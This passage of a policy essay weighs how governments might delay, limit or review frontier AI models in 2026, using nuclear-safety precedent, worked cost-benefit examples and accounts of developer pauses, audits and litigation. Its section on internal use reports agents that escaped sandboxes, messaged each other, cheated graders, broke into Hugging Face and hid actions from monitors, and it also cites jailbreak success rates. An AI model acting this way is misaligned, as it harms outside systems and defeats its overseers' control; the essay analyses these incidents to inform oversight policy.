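The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court held that the commission must ignore cost both when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it enforces that standard. Above that level, the commission may use cost-benefit analysis or not act at all. The commission rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). NRC guidelines accordingly require an ordinary backfit to improve safety substantially at a justified cost, with an exception for backfits that adequate protection demands.

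The court relied partly on the commission's own reasoning in a 1973 case, that a power plant is "no safer because it is needed". Need does not make an AI model safer either, so a developer cannot rebut evidence that a jailbreak unlocks dangerous skills by showing that customers want the model.

Money the company has already spent doesn't count either. In a 1961 case, unions objected to a construction permit for a reactor because they thought the government would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had paid for the building. The Supreme Court replied that the company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence. An AI developer that has spent heavily on training a model could be in the same position.

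Adequate protection does not require zero risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it almost certainly never would. Yet in June, officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic build safeguards nobody could bypass. No frontier model could meet that standard, so making it the minimum requirement would amount to a ban.

Copying the nuclear floor has two problems. Nuclear engineers have had decades to work out what adequate protection involves, and nobody has done the same for frontier models. Without an agreed meaning of "adequate protection", an official who thinks a strict floor would be too expensive can set a low one and say that cost played no part.

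The other problem is that AI is sometimes needed for safety. A model that finds software flaws can make other people's software safer, whereas electricity from one reactor does not make other reactors safer. If the floor counted only the attacks a model enables, it would block a model that prevents more attacks than it enables. The calculation of whether a model meets the floor should therefore include its defensive uses, but not the developer's revenue.

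A floor makes most sense for harms so large that no ordinary benefit could outweigh them, such as helping someone create a pandemic virus. For most hacking, which does less damage, officials can use proportionality to choose the form of a limit and cost-benefit analysis to choose how long it lasts.

### A worked example of a delay

Suppose a new model, if released now, would cause 40 units of harm and bring its users 25 units of benefit each month. After five months a rival will offer an equal capability. From then on the release adds no harm, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. If the government delays the release, defenders use the time to patch software, which cuts the harm between the release and month five by 30%.

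A two-month delay avoids 80 units of harm while the model is off the market. The model would have caused another 120 units of harm over the remaining three months, and patching prevents 36 of them. Users lose 50 units of benefit, so the net gain from the delay is 66 units.

| Monthly harm | Delay | Harm avoided during delay | Harm removed by patching | Benefit lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
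| 40 | 2 months | 80 | 36 | 50 | +66 |
| 40 | 5 months | 200 | 0 | 125 | +75 |
| 40 | 8 months | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 months | 20 | 9 | 50 | −21 |

Most of the gain comes from the two-month delay. Adding three more months gains only 9 units, because patching would have removed some of that harm anyway and users keep losing 25 units a month. The last three months of the eight-month delay prevent no harm and cancel the whole gain. If the monthly harm is only 10, even the two-month delay does more damage than it prevents. It breaks even at a monthly harm of about 17.

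The example assumes that users have no substitute for the model, which is odd after month five, when the rival's model is available to both users and attackers. If users can switch to it, they lose nothing more, and the eight-month delay nets 75, the same as the five-month one.

Users may also have a partial substitute from the beginning. If an older model already gives them 60% of the benefit, they lose only 10 units a month by waiting. Delaying the less harmful model by two months then produces a net gain of 9 instead of a net loss of 21, and delaying the more harmful model by five months produces a net gain of 150.

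The figure for patching also depends on someone having a model to find the flaws with. If officials stop everyone from using the new model, so patching doesn't speed up, the two-month delay nets 30 instead of 66. The main argument for a staged release over a complete stop is that giving the model to defenders first preserves the benefit of patching and reduces what users lose.

### How long until others catch up

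Five months is a reasonable guess for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from a set of 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

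AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI's more important caveat was that it could not predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable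 to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", roughly five months after Anthropic announced it.

Fasano and Fleischer's team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would benefit if governments came to distrust open models. Independent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are somewhat higher. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multistage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

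Some of these scores may exaggerate what the model can do with unfamiliar software. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Remembering code from its training helped the model in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also remember code from training, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

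The gap also depends on the model and the task. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other abilities, so an official worried about biology would need a separate estimate.

In the worked example, uncertainty about when the rival arrives affects the two-month delay less than the five-month one. If the rival arrives after four months, the two-month delay nets 54 and the five-month delay nets 35. If it arrives after seven months, they net 90 and 99.

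### How fast defenders patch

The assumption that patching removes 30% of the harm is harder to support. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew that they had patched 629 of them, about 12%.

Reviewing the flaws is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by then, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. A flaw that nobody has reviewed or reported is unlikely to be patched soon, however long the government delays a release. In May Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably leaves out the flaws they had not yet patched, which were the majority.

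Some security experts distrust Anthropic's data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws anyone had patched, and complained that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's records on behalf of the security firm VulnCheck almost five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger.

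Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, the unpatched backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but many of the flaws that Glasswing has fixed were also less dangerous than they looked.

The 12% figure may also understate the benefit of a delay. It leaves out companies that repair their own code, generally faster than volunteers do. Microsoft's largest ever update, in October, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of which Claude apparently helped to find, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. And if maintainers fix the worst flaws first, patching 12% of flaws could prevent much more than 12% of the harm. Even if patching reduces the harm by only 12%, the two-month delay in the example still has a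 net benefit of 44.

A patch protects only those who have installed it, and announcing one helps attackers. In October, two security teams using AI independently found a way to take over servers that run PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The maintainers gave about 18 hours' notice that a patch was coming. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due, after somebody accidentally released a video of the attack. Governments told website owners to go offline in the meantime. After the announcement, Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

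The maintainers still produced a fix in about a day, so defenders can move quickly when everybody is watching. But as Sundararajan points out in *Black October*, volunteers did much of the work, and the patch did not at first cover older versions of PHP. Officials who end a delay when patches come out will end it too early, because people still need time to install them.

### "Rivals will have it soon, so a limit is pointless"

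Developers and their supporters often argue that there is no point in holding back a capability that others are about to have. Set out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Rivals will soon have an equal capability.
2. Attackers will be able to use it as easily as they could have used the restricted model.
3. Nothing useful will happen in the meantime.

If all three are true, a limit on one model hurts its users and prevents no lasting harm.

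The evidence on open-weight models supports the claim that rivals will catch up soon, but how soon may depend on whether the leading model is released. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If rivals can catch up only by training on a model's answers, withholding the model delays them too. In the worked example, an eight-month delay would then avoid eight months of harm instead of five and net 120 instead of 0.

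There is also good evidence that attackers will be able to use the rival models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models it compared.

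The weakest premise is that nothing useful will happen in the meantime. Defenders have patched hundreds of flaws since April, though thousands remain. Any further benefit from the delay depends on how attackers behave. If the model lets criminals carry out more attacks every month, two months without it means fewer victims. If they would instead launch one large wave of attacks on unpatched software as soon as they could, a delay only postpones it, and patching is the only gain.

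Another defense of the conclusion is that the harm is small. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected security incidents to increase, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of risk. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he had seen little public evidence of a change.

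The wave of serious flaws that security experts called "Black October" came soon after he made that claim. Lambert still largely stands by it, but says he is nervous about it and accepts that "fine" may undersell the disruption. The October events don't settle whether he is right, because defenders found the PHP flaws using closed American models. One criminal reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies that month, but the Center for AI Safety does not say which model he used. If Lambert is right, a release does less harm per month than many people feared in April, so delaying it is worth less too.

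The argument from rivals works best when the capability is already available, as it was for the known results of Amazon's jailbreak. When rivals are still months away, officials have a good reason to end the limit once they catch up, but it may still be useful until then. The argument also weakens the developer's claim of need, because if attackers can use a rival's model, customers can too.

### "Harm cannot be undone, so delay when unsure"

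People who favour caution argue that officials should delay a model's release while they are unsure whether it is dangerous. They reason that releasing a dangerous model may do permanent harm, whereas officials can end a mistaken delay, which only postpones a safe model's benefits.

Loveless defends the government's action in June by arguing, roughly, that a fast and sweeping suspension is the "conservative move", because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

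The claim that a release cannot be undone is true of open-weight models, but only partly true of a model like Fable 5, which its developer can switch off.

The claim that a delay does no permanent harm is less convincing. If a restriction denies a hospital a tool that would have found a flaw in its software, and criminals exploit that flaw, lifting the restriction later does not undo the harm to patients. Researchers and businesses also lose time they cannot get back. Delaying a model that defenders need may do far more permanent harm than delaying a writing assistant.

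The argument also depends on officials learning something by waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, which would do 500 units of damage before anyone could fix it. A two-week test that would catch the jailbreak half the time prevents 25 units of damage on average. If users lose 25 units for each month of delay, they lose 12.5 during the test, so it is worth doing. If the test would catch only one jailbreak in five, it prevents 10 units of damage on average and isn't worth the delay.

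Officials are never completely sure, so a rule of delaying whenever they are unsure would block every release. A delay based on uncertainty should come with a test or repair that could change the decision, and a deadline for finishing it. The government partly met this condition with GPT-5.6 by running more tests in the 13 days between its limited and general release, but nobody has said what result would have kept the model off the market.

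### Who should have to prove what

An overseer can mistakenly restrict a model that would have done little harm (a *false alarm*) or allow the release of one that does serious harm (a *missed danger*). Stricter rules produce more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. Officials have a personal reason to prefer false alarms, because the public will blame them for an attack that makes the news but will rarely hear about the flaws that defenders could have fixed with a restricted model.

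The evidence an overseer should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. If restricting a harmless model causes a loss of 50 units and failing to restrict a dangerous one causes a loss of 200, officials should restrict the model once they think it more than 20% likely to be dangerous. At 20%, the expected loss is 40 units whether or not they restrict it. In the worked example, a five-month restriction of a harmless model causes a loss of 125 units, which raises the threshold to about 38%, so the government needs stronger evidence for a long limit than for a short one.

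R Street objects that the government can use export controls against a model without demonstrating actual harm. If the government had to demonstrate actual harm, it would have to wait for the first victims, which is too late if the harm is severe. But it should at least have to show a realistic route from the model to the harm and explain why attackers could not already get the same help elsewhere.

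Putting the whole burden of proof on the developer does not work either. Regulators must find a nuclear plant safe before it can operate, but their standard accepts some risk, and engineers know how to test a plant against it. An AI developer cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, but officials can fairly ask it to show that its safeguards withstood a specified amount of expert testing.

It makes sense to require evidence from whoever has the relevant information. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and how its safeguards work. The government may know which foreign groups are trying to get the model and which systems they want to attack. The person claiming a need usually knows best what the existing tools can't do. Officials should be able to hold a developer's silence about its tests against it, but not its failure to rebut secret intelligence it has never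 seen.

The burden of proof on officials should also grow over time. In the first few days after an alarming report, they may have little more than a plausible suspicion, and the expected harm from acting on it is low if the limit is short. By the time they want to extend the limit, they have had time to test the model and compare it with others. If they still can't show that the model adds a serious danger, the limit should end, even if the developer hasn't proved that the model is safe.

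## Limits on use inside the company

Customer lists and review periods apply when a model leaves the company that built it. By then, the developer's staff may have used it for months to write software, run experiments and build the next model. This internal use is the hardest for a government to limit because outsiders cannot see it and there are no rejected customers to complain to the press.

The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 can begin long after employees start using a model. The June export order applied inside Anthropic, but it barred staff based on their nationality rather than how they used the models.

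Developers also rely heavily on their own models internally. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post, it claimed that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate who led the work. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster the work goes, since a model may write ten lines where an engineer would write three.

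If officials told Anthropic to stop using its newest model internally, its engineers could go back to an older one. They would probably work more slowly, while competitors not subject to such an order would continue at their usual pace.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using *reinforcement learning* to train several research models that it did not intend to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one of these models, Internal Model 1, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many copies of it as *agents*, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. Each agent was supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer cut off from the internet and usually from other agents.

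By May 12 an agent had left a message for other agents, and by May 26 an agent had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI then tested the agents on very difficult hacking tasks. Some agents could not solve theirs, looked for answers elsewhere, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in and made some private test data public. The agents gained nothing from this. Most had already found the expected answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

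Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, 55 days after an agent first reached the internet.

These dates overlap with the government's restrictions on GPT-5.6. Officials spent two weeks deciding who could buy that model, while the main danger came from another model that was not for sale. On June 26, the day OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies, agents in OpenAI's research systems gained administrator-level access to an internal service. On July 9, when GPT-5.6 went on general sale, an agent took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

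OpenAI also gave its customers more protection than it gave itself. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI had left those protections out of the test to measure what the models could do. It also had monitors that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but had not switched them on for this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after learning exactly what they had missed.

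Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June came before that period.

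### Later disclosures and their causes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. The models had also been told that they had no internet access, so they may have thought the systems they attacked were simulated.

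A few days later the UK AI Security Institute disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Meta had also seen models escape their sandboxes. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case they found public Securities and Exchange Commission information and posted it elsewhere. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the agencies found no sign that the agents had reached private information.

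By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases may have been as mild as the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the number is better evidence of how often agents go beyond their instructions than of how much damage they do.

The behavior comes partly from training. OpenAI found that one training run rewarded the agents for cheating, and that they cheated in more complicated ways as the run went on. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several models already on sale behaved much better. The attacks were simulated and Anthropic ran the experiment itself, but the result fits what happened at OpenAI.

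If a model can become dangerous during training, a review just before release comes too late to protect outsiders. Reviewers may also miss the problem. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

No government ordered the pauses that followed, so each company decided for itself what to stop.

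| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests; sales to customers | After two weeks; the largest run on August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training; staff use of Claude; sales to customers | Mostly by August 31, with some environments still paused |
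| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales to customers | October 1, after 11 days |

OpenAI had reasons for its summer pause besides Hugging Face. In early August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A spokesperson said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

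OpenAI kept smaller training runs going to study how its models behaved and check the new safeguards. When it moved work to more secure systems, it put safety research first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Exempting these runs from a pause is sensible because engineers cannot tell whether a repair works without running the model. The exemption also makes a pause harder for outsiders to judge, since a small run that tests a safeguard may also teach the company how to train a better model.

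In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But two weeks later it disclosed that it had suspended some training for several weeks. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this suspension as smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

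Anthropic had given up more in the spring, before any of these incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. But it did not announce a stop to its engineers' use of Claude. In August it extended monitoring to most of that use instead.

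OpenAI stopped internal use in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on October 1. A leading developer can therefore manage without its best models for 11 days, but doing without them for months would be much harder.

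Neither company took a product off sale. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available even though copies of it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The extra safeguards on the customer version are a reasonable defence of keeping it on sale, but the company also had a large commercial interest in doing so.

The pauses did lead to repairs. In September OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes internal deployment a separate stage, and a model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model passes. Its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it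 monitors, which would be a considerable disadvantage if competitors did without it.

### Reporting duties and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that mention internal use. It requires large developers to explain in their published safety plans how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

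The law counts a single incident as "catastrophic" only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that. Most of the incidents that developers must report promptly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so OpenAI may not have had to tell California about the break-in.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must report serious incidents and give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including any use of that model to develop or evaluate others. They must submit this report when they put the model on the EU market, so a research model that stays inside an American company might never require one.

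The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, covers training as well as deployment. According to Crowell & Moring, the companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings.

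On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also lets the companies choose their auditors and sets no common method of testing. Auditors may prefer easy tests in order to keep their clients.

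Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Still, if a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives.

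### Putting outside evaluators in the company

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer, with ongoing access to its models and records. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had run a pilot review at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, and it shows why they need to stay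 long enough to check the fixes.

Developers can object that evaluators would learn trade secrets, and that a spy could steal an evaluator's account to gain access to an unreleased model. The company can reduce both risks by having evaluators work on its own computers and publish their conclusions without the technical details. Keeping evaluators independent is harder when the company decides what they may examine. A law could let evaluators choose what to examine and require them to report serious dangers directly to an overseer.

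The government would also have to trust the evaluators. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump officials have been suspicious of the best-qualified groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. If there were published qualifications for auditors, both sides could argue about whether a group meets them, which would be more useful than arguing about ideology. California passed a law this autumn that creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

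### Approving large training runs

An overseer could go further and require approval before a developer starts a large training run, so that officials could intervene before a dangerous model exists. But the evidence they need often appears only during training. At OpenAI, the agents' cheating and secret communication increased as the run went on, so an official who had studied the plans in April would probably have approved them.

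Approval in stages would work better. OpenAI held back its largest run in August while it looked for problems in smaller ones. A regulator could require the same sequence and examine the results of the smaller runs before letting the company continue. To do this well, officials would need evaluators inside the company, or they would have to rely on the company's own account of those runs.

The main objection is competition with China. Asked about slowing down, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead. A short pause uses up only part of that lead. In hacking, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, trailed by four to seven months. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so even if each delayed the company by its full length, they used up between an eighth and a fifth of that time. If three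 successive runs a year each had to wait 30 days for approval, the delays would use up much more.

Better security can also protect the lead, because a foreign government that stole a model's weights would catch up immediately. Anthropic worries about both theft of its weights and its models breaking out, and some defences help against both, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters.

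Letting the companies set the pace also creates a legal problem. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Developers could pause together so that none falls behind, but agreeing to do so would risk a lawsuit. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry, and a statute could remove the antitrust risk. But the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

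### Capping automated research

A cap on the computing power that developers use for automated research would target the use of models to help build better models. In principle, staff could still use agents for other work. But an agent that speeds up a company's software may improve both a product and the company's training system, and the company would decide how to label that work.

A fixed cap would also weaken with every new model. If the cost of research tasks fell by two thirds with each generation, as Irregular's estimate of the cost of hacking did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the same cap would allow three times as much automated research after one generation and nine times as much after two. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap or measure the research directly, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

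Safety research raises another difficulty, because developers increasingly want to automate it too. Companies would do less of it if it counted against the cap, but exempting it would give them a reason to call ordinary research safety research. Monitoring of AI agents should clearly be exempt, since otherwise a company could make room for more research by monitoring them less.

It is easier for an inspector to check whether a data centre is running, and perhaps how much computing it uses, than to check what the computing is for. Embedded evaluators could learn this from company records, but only in companies that let them in. An international cap would therefore need inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories. In September, Trump and Xi agreed only to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate their safety efforts.

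## Reasons, review and equal treatment

A company that loses a product may never agree that the government was right to restrict it. It can still accept the decision if officials reached it fairly. For frontier models, a fair process has five requirements:

- *A stated reason.* Officials tell the developer what harm they fear and how the model could cause it.
- *A known standard.* Developers can find out before a release what would lead officials to restrict a model.
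- *A chance to answer.* The developer sees the evidence, or a summary of it, and can dispute it or fix the problem. In an emergency this can happen just after the order.
- *Review by someone else.* A person who took no part in the decision can overturn it.
- *Like treatment of like models.* Models with similar abilities and safeguards face similar limits, whoever makes them.

A developer cannot answer an objection that officials have not explained, and a reviewer without a standard can rely only on personal opinion. But the fairness of the process does not determine whether the decision is good. For example, officials could treat all models equally by banning them all.

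Letting a company answer also protects officials from bad information, especially from companies with a commercial interest. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, claims that the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on "inaccurate" information from the chipmaker's competitors when it restricted exports to the company in 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025) reports that the company also accuses the bureau of illegally withholding the documents. These are one side's allegations, but the risk also existed in June 2026, because Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models.

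### How the 2026 interventions compare

| Intervention | Stated reason | Known standard | Chance to answer | Review by someone else | Like treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to wider access to Mythos Preview, April | Misuse and scarce computing power, according to press reports | None | Yes, in several weeks of talks | None | Doubtful, since OpenAI offered a similar model in May |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | None in the letter; a jailbreak, according to David Sacks the next day | None published | A few hours before the order, two weeks of talks after it | Appeal inside the Commerce Department; no court ruling | Doubtful, since other models could reproduce the known results |
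| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | None published | Yes, during previews and further tests | None | Partly; OpenAI got a request where Anthropic got an order |
| Voluntary framework, since August | National security, in general terms | Classified threshold, unpublished rules | Developers can ask whether a model is covered | None outside the government | Closed models only |

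None of the four had a standard that developers could read in advance. OpenAI had a better chance to answer than Anthropic did, partly because nobody was using GPT-5.6 yet and officials could wait.

In June, four members of Congress raised most of these issues in a letter to the Commerce Department, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether officials had tested all models against the same standard and whether other models with the same capability remained in public use. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order and had a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting, so secrecy was a weak reason not to answer.

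According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the House hearing in July that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies when they should use open rules that apply to everyone.

Anthropic had a right to appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone directly harmed by a bureau action 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. An appeal might at least have produced the explanation that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lacked. But the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, works for Lutnick, and the order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler suspended it.

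The order also interrupted testing that could have helped officials judge the danger. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the June order canceled. Legion is American, but the order covered some of its software developers, who are Canadians working from Canada. The company said it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. It was still negotiating, and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

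Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports Legion's argument that AI moves so fast that a company can never catch up after a suspension.

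This claim of need looks exaggerated. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and models from Anthropic's competitors. Legion's rivals had lost Fable 5 at the same time, so the suspension gave them no obvious advantage. A judge would probably have asked about this, because a company seeking an injunction has to show it will suffer irreparable harm without one.

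Legion's legal argument was stronger. Legion claimed that the order went beyond the government's powers under export and sanctions law, partly because a model's answers count as protected "informational materials". It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. But Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review, so Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick lacked the power to issue the order, which is harder than showing that he used his power badly.

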